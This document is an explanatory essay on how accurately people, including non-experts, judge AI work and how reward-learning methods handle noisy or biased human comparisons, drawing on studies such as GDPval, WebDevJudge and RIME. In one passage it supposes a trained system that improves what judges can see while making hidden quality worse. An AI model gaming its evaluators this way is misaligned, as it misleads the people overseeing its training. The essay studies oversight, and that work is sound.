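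*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. It also found that the second measure can be used in place of agreement between separate groups, but it recommends that researchers require a value of at least .8 on that measure instead of the usual .7.

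By this measure, the novices were the most reliable judges in the mathematics study, at .97, compared with .93 and .89 for the two halves of the expert group and .86 and .73 for the two halves of the student group. Nine people can produce a very stable ranking by judging how clearly scripts are laid out. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) gives a purer example of consistency without accuracy, in which assessors just count the words in each answer.

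More comparisons would barely have improved these novices' agreement with the experts. Random errors in a ranking weaken its correlation with another ranking, and the standard correction is to divide the correlation by √R, where R is the first ranking's reliability. For the novices, this raises the correlation from .64 to .64/√.97, or .65. Even with unlimited comparisons, they would still have disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of pairs, because almost all of their disagreement was systematic.

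### How much judging skill survives

People who can't perform a skill seem to judge it almost as well as those who can when the result is in plain view, but much worse when they have to predict the result from the performer's body. A student who has never held a basketball can see that the ball is about to drop through the hoop. But when predicting shots, the coaches, journalists and students beat chance by less than half as much as the players did.

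The vault lies in between, because it is a finished movement but a judge needs a trained eye to tell a good one from a mediocre one. Learning what to look for seems to replace most of what a gymnast knows from doing it. Watching a lot may not be enough, since the basketball coaches and journalists had watched plenty of basketball. But nobody had trained them to predict free throws, whereas gymnastics judges train for the task researchers tested them on.

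In the mathematics study, the novices' margin over chance was about two thirds of the experts', assuming that the agreement between the two halves of the expert group is the best anyone could achieve. This overstates how well a single novice judges, because the figure comes from the pooled comparisons of nine people, while the basketball figures are averages of individual performance.

It also treats the experts' ranking as correct. The experts tended to prefer longer scripts, perhaps because students who understood more wrote more, or perhaps because length impressed the experts too. If length did impress them, some of the novices' apparent skill is a mistake they shared with the experts. Jones and Alcock checked the rankings against the students' marks on five other pieces of work from the same course. The average correlation with those marks was .31 for the experts' ranking and .20 for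 the students' own, but the five sets of marks had an average correlation of only .35 with one another, so they are a poor guide to who understood the mathematics best.

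## How well do people rank AI work they could not produce?

Like Jones and Alcock, most researchers who study how people judge AI work have no good independent measure of quality. When two people compare reports, websites or medical advice, researchers can usually tell only whether those two people agree. Research ideas are an exception, because someone can carry out two ideas and see which works better.

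### Predicting which research idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper that had tested both ideas on several standard tests, or benchmarks. For example, a pair might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, compared by how often they succeed. The researchers counted an idea as better if it won on more benchmarks. Judges saw the goal and a description of each idea, but no results.

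Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, judged 45 pairs on five topics, with five researchers to a topic. About two thirds of them had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about the same as chance.

Forty-five pairs are too few to show that the experts had no skill. A group that is right 60% of the time in the long run would do this badly about once in twelve attempts. Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60.0% for the best expert on each topic, but they picked those experts by their results on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, so the 60.0% isn't evidence of skill.

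The experts also agreed less than it seems from how often their answers matched the majority (75.1% of the time), because each expert's own vote counts toward that majority. Five people tossing coins would each match their own majority 69% of the time. Some of the experts' agreement also came from a shared mistake. In a subset of pairs where the more mathematically complex idea did worse, the complexity often misled them.

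The descriptions contain clues to the outcome that a model can learn to use without seeing the results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes and let it look up older papers. It got 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs right. It also got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, though that is too few pairs to settle much. Without this training, the model did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues also checked whether it was just choosing the newer or longer idea, and found only a slight preference for length.

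So besides not knowing the result, the experts didn't know which features of an idea predict success, perhaps because researchers rarely get to learn this. The experts had published an average of about 19 papers each, while the model trained on thousands of outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models, using outcomes from public leaderboards.

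### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

A second study of research ideas found that judges erred in one direction. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 24 ideas from an AI system and 19 from human researchers, all already scored by experts, and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Expert reviewers then scored the projects without knowing whether the ideas came from humans or AI.

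| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four measures before anyone tried the ideas, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but their final deficit could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the experts' preference for the AI ideas didn't last once the ideas were tried, but it doesn't establish whether the human ideas were better.

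The first reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the paper would be good if the experiments succeeded. Later reviewers could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, cost a lot to run, or had been compared only with weak methods. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had also used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, and some reviewers counted this against the result. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

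The first reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of the AI ideas by 1.9 points and that of the human ideas by 0.05. If their errors had only been random, both groups' scores should have fallen by about the same amount. This comparison assumes that the later scores, which are still opinions but come from people who had seen the experiments, are closer to the truth. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the gap may be different in other fields.

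The judges in both studies were specialists, and most could probably have carried out the ideas themselves. But they had to rank the ideas without knowing how they would turn out, and finding out takes a hundred hours of work. Being able to do the work doesn't help much if the ranking depends on a result that nobody has seen yet.

### Professionals who judge their own kind of work

Judges of finished work don't have to guess the outcome, but there is often no benchmark to show which judges are right. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on computer-based tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, nursing and real estate work. A task took an experienced professional seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

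Two professionals who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, where a tie from one and a preference from the other counts as half an agreement. By the bounds from earlier, their average accuracy could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. A narrower estimate needs an assumption about their mistakes. Leaving ties aside, suppose each judge is right with probability a on every pair and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

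agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

For 71% agreement, a is about 82%. If the judges share misconceptions, their real accuracy could be much lower.

Some of the disagreement may reflect different priorities rather than mistakes. The professionals also considered style and format, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model overall, stood out for the appearance of its work, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Someone who cares about slide design and someone who checks the sums can prefer different presentations without either being wrong about them. Judges had the same difficulty with the dropped toast.

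These professionals could do the work themselves, so their 71% agreement is little direct evidence about judges who can't. Less able judges would not necessarily agree less, as the mathematics novices showed.

### Website users, experts and a checklist

Websites are easier to judge in one respect, because anyone can open one and click on it. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started with a collection of user requests such as "build a book review page". For each request, two AI models had built a website and the user had said which was better. Requesting a website takes no programming skill, so many of these users probably could not have built the sites, although the study doesn't report how many.

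Li and colleagues then had two experts try out both websites for 100 of the requests and choose again. For another comparison, they wrote a checklist for each of 50 requests and had two judges use it.

| Who agreed with whom | All pairs | Leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| The experts and the original users | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two judges with a checklist | 92.0% | 95.5% |

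The experts disagreed mainly about whether either website in a pair was better, and they seldom preferred different ones. A training method that requires a choice for every pair would therefore collect many choices about differences that one expert can't see or doesn't care about.

The users and the experts chose opposite websites in almost a quarter of the cases where neither called a tie. Li and colleagues suspected that the users' answers reflected personal taste more than quality. But users also know what they wanted when they typed the request, which the experts don't. That makes users better at noticing when a page isn't the kind they had in mind, though experts may be better at noticing that a search button fails. The agreement rate can't show which of these advantages explains a given disagreement.

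The checklists were yes-or-no tests of whether a website did what the request asked, how good it was on the page, and how it behaved in use. They brought the judges' agreement close to that of one person answering twice. But judges using the same checklist will miss the same faults that it leaves out. A checklist makes a judge more accurate only if its author knew what to check, just as Hopper's judges relied on researchers who had worked out what good movement looks like.

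### When doctors prefer an answer that isn't safer

In a comparison, people choose the answer they think is better overall, but someone who relies on that answer may care most about one property, such as safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between AI answers to medical questions. The clinicians also rated each answer on several criteria, from −2 for a severe failure to +2 for a strong answer. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the ratings were complete enough to check whether the clinicians' choices matched their own ratings.

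| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the figures for single choices support a milder conclusion. When a clinician rated one answer as less harmful than the other, she preferred it 93% of the time. The larger problem is that she saw no difference in harmlessness in 42% of choices. In 19.8% of all comparisons, the chosen answer was no better on any of the safety-related criteria, so a program that learns from these choices will learn about something other than safety.

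That something seems to be partly presentation. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers. A statistical model given only the answers' length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than one given only accuracy and harmlessness (0.59 versus 0.55, where 0 means no information about the choices and 1 means perfect prediction). But these scores don't separate style from substance, because leaving out an important symptom is a medical fault as well as a lack of completeness, and a doctor who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything.

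Clinicians also marked about 50% of longer answers as inaccurate or misleading, compared with 24% of shorter ones. Longer and more complicated cases had more of these failures too, so difficult questions may explain some of the gap. Even so, length will often mislead a judge who takes it as a sign of quality.

The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings. The second most preferred, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. Elhassan and colleagues point out that the models received different mixtures of questions, so this isn't a fair test of which is safer.

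All these results compare a clinician's preference with her own opinion of the same answers. If she doesn't notice that a recommended dose is dangerous, she may choose that answer and also rate it as harmless, and her choice will count as consistent with safety. The 93% therefore measures how consistent clinicians are. Patient outcomes could have shown how accurate they were, but the study didn't record them.

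### Judging six answers from the same model

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied AI judges but also tested people on easy and hard comparisons. Twenty graduate students judged answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one capable model wrote all six. Two students judged each pair, and they saw the answers in opposite orders.

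The students gave conflicting judgements on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. They spent 10.4 minutes on each hard pair and 7.3 on each easy one, so they weren't simply rushing through the hard ones.

Such conflicts limit how accurate the students can have been, even when nobody knows the right answers. Each question had 30 judgements, two on each of 15 pairs. Feng and colleagues calculated the smallest number that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single order, possibly with ties. That number averaged 2.2 for the easy sets and 6.5 for the hard ones. If the six answers have a true order, at least that many judgements must be wrong, so the students' accuracy was at most about 93% on the easy sets and 78% on the hard ones, and may have been much lower.

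The hard set resembles the comparisons judges make in training, where both answers usually come from the same model. The easy set is closer to a public contest between strong and weak chatbots. A judge's record in such a contest may therefore be a poor guide to how well she can train a model.

### How many judgements a close comparison needs

If single judgements are unreliable, researchers can collect more of them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many they need to tell which of two systems people prefer. If people prefer one system with probability ½ + δ, leaving out ties, the number is approximately

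n = 2.63 / δ².

With this many judgements, researchers have a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If people prefer one system 60% of the time, the margin δ is 0.1 and n is 263. Halving δ quadruples n, so if they prefer it 55% of the time, n is 1,051.

The formula concerns what people prefer, so to find out which system is better, researchers also have to allow for the judges' mistakes. Suppose one system gives the better answer to 60% of questions, and the judges' ranking accuracy is *a*, regardless of which system gave the better answer. The judges will then prefer that system's answer on a share 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) of the questions.

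| Ranking accuracy | Share of judgements for the better system | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 263 |
| 90% | 58% | About 410 |
| 75% | 55% | 1,051 |
| 60% | 52% | About 6,600 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 40% | 48% | More judgements favour the wrong system |

If judges make random mistakes, more judgments are needed to compare the attempts, but the winner doesn't change. If judges are wrong more often than right, a large study will produce the wrong result with high statistical confidence.

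Judges often prefer one model only slightly over another. Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, with at least 200 judgements per pair. In six pairs, visitors preferred one model by 60 to 40 or less. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 judgements to establish which model visitors prefer. In a collection of code comparisons, where judges could see what happened when the code ran, 41% were 60 to 40 or closer, compared with 14% for images.

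The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. If each pair of judgements has a correlation of 0.001, any number of them contains at most as much information as 1,000 independent ones, so the comparison that needs 1,051 can never reach its target. Lee found almost no extra correlation between judgements of the same question in the Chatbot Arena data, but this check can't detect a taste that all visitors share, such as a preference for long answers.

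### Why the same judge gets worse as the system improves

Akrour and colleagues expected judges to struggle near the end of training, when the attempts are all good and differ little. The students' results on answers from a single model and the *GDPval* results both fit this expectation. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals agreed most about the work of the weakest models, because it was easiest to distinguish from the human work.

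A small difference isn't always hard to judge, since someone with a good stopwatch can tell which of two runners was a tenth of a second faster. But training also makes the judge's task harder by removing the differences she can see and leaving those she can't.

Suppose someone who can't program is helping to train a system that writes booking software. At first, many of the programs crash, and she prefers the ones that run. After enough comparisons, nearly every program runs, so she can no longer choose between them that way. The remaining programs may differ in whether they charge a customer twice when two people book the last seat at the same moment. She was never able to judge that, so the comparisons are now harder for her even though her judgment is no worse than before.

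Visible flaws in AI work can be easy to remove. In *GDPval*, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which any judge could have noticed. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated the squares by telling the model to check its files more carefully, and professionals then preferred its work five percentage points more often. Without the squares, judges had to base their choices on something else, such as whether the figures in the files were right.

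A simple model shows how far accuracy can fall. Suppose the difference in quality between two attempts is v + h, where v is the part the judge can see and h is the part she can't. She bases her answer on v + e, where e is a random error. If v, h and e are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the correlation between what she perceives and the true difference is

r = σᵥ² / √((σᵥ² + σₕ²)(σᵥ² + σₑ²)),

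where each σ is the typical size of that part. Her ranking accuracy is then ½ + arcsin(r)/π, by the same formula that converted the correlations between rankings of gymnasts. In the table, hidden differences and random errors both have a typical size of 1 throughout, and only the visible differences shrink.

| Typical visible difference | Accuracy of one judgement | Accuracy after unlimited repeats |
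|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 94% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 56% |

The last column shows the results when enough people with the same blind spot judge each pair for their random errors to average out. This helps at every stage, but only up to a point, because the part of the difference they all miss can't affect their answers.

The table also assumes that hidden quality is unrelated to visible quality. If they tend to rise together, as neat diagrams and mathematical understanding seem to, the judge's accuracy will be higher than in the table. If a system improves what she sees by making what she doesn't see worse, her accuracy can fall below 50%.

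## Which errors in the comparisons can a learner correct?

A program can learn the right objective from comparisons that are often wrong, as long as the mistakes cancel out. If eleven judges compare the same two answers, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if all eleven learned the subject from the same faulty textbook, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will be no more accurate than a single judge.

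Most groups fall in between. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, because something about those pairs misleads people. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 60%.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, a fifth of pairs misleading | Majority right, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
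| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The misleading pairs hardly affect the result with eleven judges, but with 101 they account for practically all the remaining mistakes, and adding more judges won't remove them.

A single judge's mistakes can also cancel out, even if she sees each pair only once, because the reward model has to fit one function to all her answers. If she sometimes presses the wrong key, nothing in the clips predicts when, so these mistakes don't bias the function in any particular direction. But if she always overrates high jumps, her mistakes depend on the height of the jump, and the reward model will learn to overrate high jumps too.

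Random mistakes still distort the size of the leads. Suppose a judge gives the opposite of her intended answer 30% of the time, whatever the pair. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her answers will estimate a true lead of 1 as 0.37 and a true lead of 5 as 0.83. The order is preserved, but the larger lead now looks little more than twice the smaller one instead of five times, so a policy may give up one large benefit for a few small ones. Designers who know the error rate can include it in the model and recover the true leads, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do by allowing for random answers.

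### An accurate model of the wrong objective

Such an allowance doesn't help with a judge who consistently applies the wrong criterion, such as one who always prefers the higher backflip. Researchers often test a reward model by checking whether it predicts comparisons held back from training. A model of this judge could score near 100%. A model of an expert who uses the right criterion but slips 10% of the time can't be expected to score above 90%, because nobody can predict her slips. The test therefore favours the model of the wrong objective.

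The algebra shows why the comparisons can't reveal the problem. Many researchers add a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula and call it the judge's rationality:

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).

If β is 0, the judge chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always prefers the clip with the higher reward. Her answers depend only on β multiplied by the lead, so a judge with a β of 2 answers a lead of 1 the same way a judge with a β of 1 answers a lead of 2. If β is −1, she tends to choose the worse clip, and her answers match those of a judge with a β of 1 who wants the opposite. A learner therefore cannot distinguish a competent judge with one goal from an incompetent judge with another, no matter how many comparisons it sees.

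*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) estimates a person's goal and expertise together from her demonstrations of a task. It defines expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best fit one's own internal objective. By that definition, the judge who always prefers the higher jump is an expert. The estimate therefore shows how consistently someone pursues her own goal, not whether that goal is the right one.

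### Two models of a judge's mistakes

To correct random mistakes, the learner needs some assumption about when they happen. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues used what they called a ridge model. Let z be the true difference in value between the first attempt and the second, and let δ be the judge's limit. If the difference is larger than δ in either direction, she is always right. Otherwise, she prefers the first attempt with probability

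(δ + z) / (2δ).

Suppose a judge ranks flips by how far the robot turns, and her limit is 60 degrees, meaning she never makes a mistake when two flips differ by more than that. If the robot turns 24 degrees further in the first flip than in the second, she prefers the first with probability (60 + 24)/120, or 70%. If it turns equally far in both, the probability is 50%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference grows but never disappear. The table compares this judge with a Bradley-Terry judge who is equally sensitive to very small differences.

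| Difference in rotation | Chance of a mistake, ridge model | Chance of a mistake, Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 50% |
| 12° | 40% | 40% |
| 24° | 30% | 31% |
| 60° | 0% | 12% |
| 120° | 0% | 2% |

The two models are nearly the same for close pairs but differ greatly on mistakes about obvious pairs. Under the ridge model with a known limit of 60 degrees, a wrong answer about two flips that differ by 100 degrees is impossible, so a learner that received one would permanently rule out the true objective.

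Akrour and colleagues recognised that one unusually large mistake could do this. Their program therefore treated the limit as unknown, allowed it to change from one answer to the next, and assumed only that it lay somewhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaged over all these limits, the chance of a right answer is

½ + (|z| / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|)),

for differences up to M. With M at 60 degrees and a difference of 24, this gives 88%. The figure is higher than 70% because the judge's limit may be below 24 degrees, in which case she is always right. Allowing the limit to change also suits a project in which several people take turns as the judge.

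### What happens when a program underestimates its judge

Akrour and colleagues found that setting M very high can lead to more mistakes, even though the model then allows for mistakes of any size. They simulated a judge in a small world of 25 squares, where the program had to learn which squares she valued. They gave her a true M of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the program assumed either the same value or a higher one, which underestimated her competence. The quality of the learned policy depended mostly on her true competence. But the more the program underestimated her, the more mistakes she made, however competent she really was.

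Akrour and colleagues explain that a program learns faster if it treats its judge's answers as reliable, so it soon shows her better attempts, which are easier to rank. If it treats her answers as unreliable, it learns slowly and keeps showing her poor attempts, which are hard to tell apart. She then makes more mistakes, although her ability hasn't changed.

The program never overestimated the judge in the experiment, so the result is an argument against needless caution but not for trusting judges blindly. The effect also depends on the task. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, two comparisons were enough on average, whatever the true and assumed values of M.

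### Simulated judges with human faults

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a standard set of simulated judges so that researchers can quickly test learning methods against different kinds of error.

| Simulated judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
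| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are too poor |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Counts each step only 90% as much as the step after it |

They used these judges to train two walking robots and two robot arms with two leading methods. One method, PEBBLE, first lets the robot practise varied movements without a judge, so that the first clips are worth comparing. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle and from the judges that skipped pairs or called them equal, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken judges. On a four-legged robot, the judges that skipped pairs or called them equal were more useful than the oracle, so letting people decline a hard comparison may do little harm and may even help.

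Of the six judges, only the myopic one makes systematic errors. It never answers at random, but it gives a step 22 steps before the end of a clip only a tenth of the weight of the last step. This bias did surprisingly little harm in later tests in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). With PEBBLE, a two-legged walking robot scored 763 on average when trained by the myopic judge and 877 when trained by the oracle. A robot arm learned to press a button almost perfectly with either judge. A robot that walks well at the end of a clip has probably walked well before that, so the bias seldom changes which clip wins. The bias would matter more for a robot that knocks over a glass and then lays a plate neatly.

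### Removing suspicious answers

Cheng and colleagues also developed RIME, a method for finding wrong answers and removing them before they distort the reward model. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions, so once the reward model has picked up the pattern in the judge's answers, an answer that it finds very improbable may be a mistake. RIME leaves such answers out of the next round of fitting, but if the reward model gave an answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the answer and uses it.

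They tested this with simulated judges who gave wrong answers at random.

| Task | Comparisons | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice as many comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, score | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking, score | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, success rate | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Doubling the number of comparisons made up for much of the damage, as expected when errors are random. Filtering also helped. With 30% of answers wrong and the larger number of comparisons, RIME, which filters the answers, succeeded at the button task 80% of the time, compared with 22% for PEBBLE.

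But the filter detects unusual answers, which aren't always wrong. Suppose 70% of the answers about backflips come from people who prefer high jumps and 30% from an expert who looks at rotation. Where the two criteria conflict, the reward model will learn the majority's preference, and the expert's answers will look like mistakes. RIME may then discard or reverse the expert's correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues judged the backflip clips themselves. Cheng and colleagues instead recruited five students from unrelated fields who knew nothing about robotics, and told them only that the robot should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 answers disagreed with a reward formula that experts had written. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

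This is encouraging evidence that people can teach a movement while getting many comparisons wrong, but it comes from only one task, where people easily understand success. Some of the 40% may be reasonable disagreement with the formula, which is only one attempt to define a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that human mistakes may not resemble the simulated ones.

### Which judge should answer?

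Companies usually collect comparisons from many people and then fit the reward model as if one person had given them all. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note that three well-known language model training projects did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. They also cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Bradley-Terry judge can represent a mixture of different ones.

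Suppose half the answers come from a nearly perfect judge and half from someone who tosses a coin. Together they prefer the better attempt 75% of the time, however much better it is. If a beats b and b beats c in 75% of answers, the Bradley-Terry model estimates each lead at 1.1 in log-odds. It adds the two leads and predicts that a will beat c in 90% of answers, but the real figure is still 75%.

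Designers who know how accurate each judge is can do better by giving more weight to the more accurate judges. If mistakes are independent, a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by 9, while one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. One 90% judge should therefore overrule five 60% judges who all disagree with her, because their combined factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

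A judge's accuracy can also depend on the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four judges who each specialised in a different range of a robot's behaviour. A robot learning to walk scored an average of 259 with randomly chosen judges and 890 with the most expert judge for each pair. On the task of balancing a pole, the score rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely over the five runs. Some pairs fell between the specialities, so no judge was good at comparing them. Pairing more similar clips can reduce this problem, but such pairs can also be uninformative.

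Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the program each judge's true level of expertise in each area, so their experiment shows how much this information could help but not how to obtain it. They note that nobody has direct access to this information about real people.

The most accurate judge is also not always the most useful. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that mistakes can reveal how far apart two options are. Suppose restaurant A is better than restaurant B. A judge with a β of 1 prefers A 62% of the time if its lead is 0.5 and 88% of the time if its lead is 2. A judge with a β of 20 almost always prefers A in both cases, so her answers show that A is better but not by how much.

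Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated judges who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. After each answer, the program calculated which judge's next answer would probably improve its estimate most. It tended to select accurate judges first, to determine which features were good or bad, and less accurate ones later, to determine how much each feature mattered. This worked better than always selecting the most accurate judge.

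The advantage depends on mistakes becoming rarer as one option's lead over the other grows, and on the program having an exact measure of how error-prone each judge is. If someone presses the wrong key 10% of the time regardless of the options, her mistakes contain no information about the size of the lead. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic biases.

Freedman and colleagues extend the idea to judges who charge different prices, and they let the program choose whether to ask anyone. In their example, a program that recommends conferences to a student can ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper are most relevant to her. One answers at random, one is slightly better than chance, and one is almost always right. A program that could choose which professor to ask did much better than one that got a random professor each time, which typically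 failed to find the best conference. But the professors differ only in how noisy their answers are. They all have the same idea of relevance, and the program treats that idea as correct.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In principle, a program can estimate how accurate judges are from how often they agree. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, and each is right equally often whichever attempt is better. If their accuracies are ½ + d₁, ½ + d₂ and ½ + d₃, then judges 1 and 2 agree on a fraction ½ + 2d₁d₂ of the pairs of attempts, and the same formula holds for the other two combinations of judges. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

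The same agreement rates also correspond to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because three judges who are usually wrong agree just as often as three who are usually right. Someone has to assume that the judges are better than chance. This is often reasonable, but the comparisons can't establish it.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose one judge always picks the better backflip, and the other two are right 60% of the time but agree with each other on 95% of pairs because both prefer high jumps. The perfect judge agrees with each of them on 60% of pairs. The calculation estimates her accuracy at 61% and theirs at 97%. A program that weighted the judges by these estimates would almost ignore the perfect judge.

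### When the model of the judge is slightly wrong

No formula describes a real person exactly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the formula matters. The paper covers programs that infer a goal from demonstrations, so its results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

In the worst case, a tiny error in a program's assumptions about how a person behaves can lead it to infer a completely wrong goal. Hong and colleagues proved this for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They showed how to construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes in every situation, but whose behaviour is changed at precisely the actions in the data. Real people are unlikely to differ from the program's assumptions in this way.

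Under a condition that rules out such abrupt behaviour, the news is better. Hong and colleagues proved that

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the program's model of her, and c is a positive number that the condition guarantees. Halving D halves the largest possible error. But if c is very small, the formula allows a large error even when the model of the person is good. Roughly, this happens when people with different goals would behave almost alike, so that their behaviour contains little information about what they want.

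Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players often crashed before reaching it because they didn't allow for gravity. The program had to infer where the pad was, and its estimates improved steadily as the researchers replaced the assumption of near-perfect steering with a model of how these people really steered.

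A learner can correct even a systematic error if it has the right description of that error. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes she can see both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better. A program that accounts for how far she can see won't make that inference.

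Another approach is to assume less about the judge. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied people who score something on several criteria and then give an overall score. Researchers commonly assume that the overall score is a weighted sum of the criteria, but no choice of weights can represent a hotel guest who gives little credit for a good location when the room is dirty. Kitch and Shah proved that when people combine criteria in complicated ways, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each criterion can rank items about as badly as guessing.

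Their own method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It stays close to a weighted sum unless the data support something more complicated. On real hotel ratings, its avoidable prediction error, the part a better model could remove, was up to 69% lower than that of a weighted sum. The gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings, and the method needs scores on each criterion, which simple comparisons don't provide.

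It also learns only what evaluators value, which may differ from what they should value. Kitch and Shah applied it to reviews for ICLR 2026, an AI conference, and replaced each reviewer's way of combining criteria with the group's. Under a simplified model of how the conference decides, this would change nearly 16% of decisions. The method would correct for a reviewer who gives presentation unusually high weight, but if all reviewers give it too much weight, the corrected scores will too.

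### What verified answers add

Exposing a consistent but incompetent judge requires outside information, such as a measurement of how far the robot turned, the result of an attack on a program or the outcome of an experiment. A few verified answers can be enough to catch a judge with no skill. With ten verified pairs, a judge who is 90% accurate gets at least eight right 93% of the time, while someone who guesses does so only about 5% of the time.

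Ten random pairs may not be enough to identify a judge who uses the wrong criterion. If the robot that jumps higher also turns further in 90% of pairs, a judge who prefers high jumps will do as well as an expert with 90% accuracy. The designer should choose pairs in which the two criteria conflict, such as a high jump with no rotation and a low but complete flip. The judge who looks at height will get every such pair wrong. An expert who is right 90% of the time on these pairs would get three in a row wrong only once in a thousand tries.

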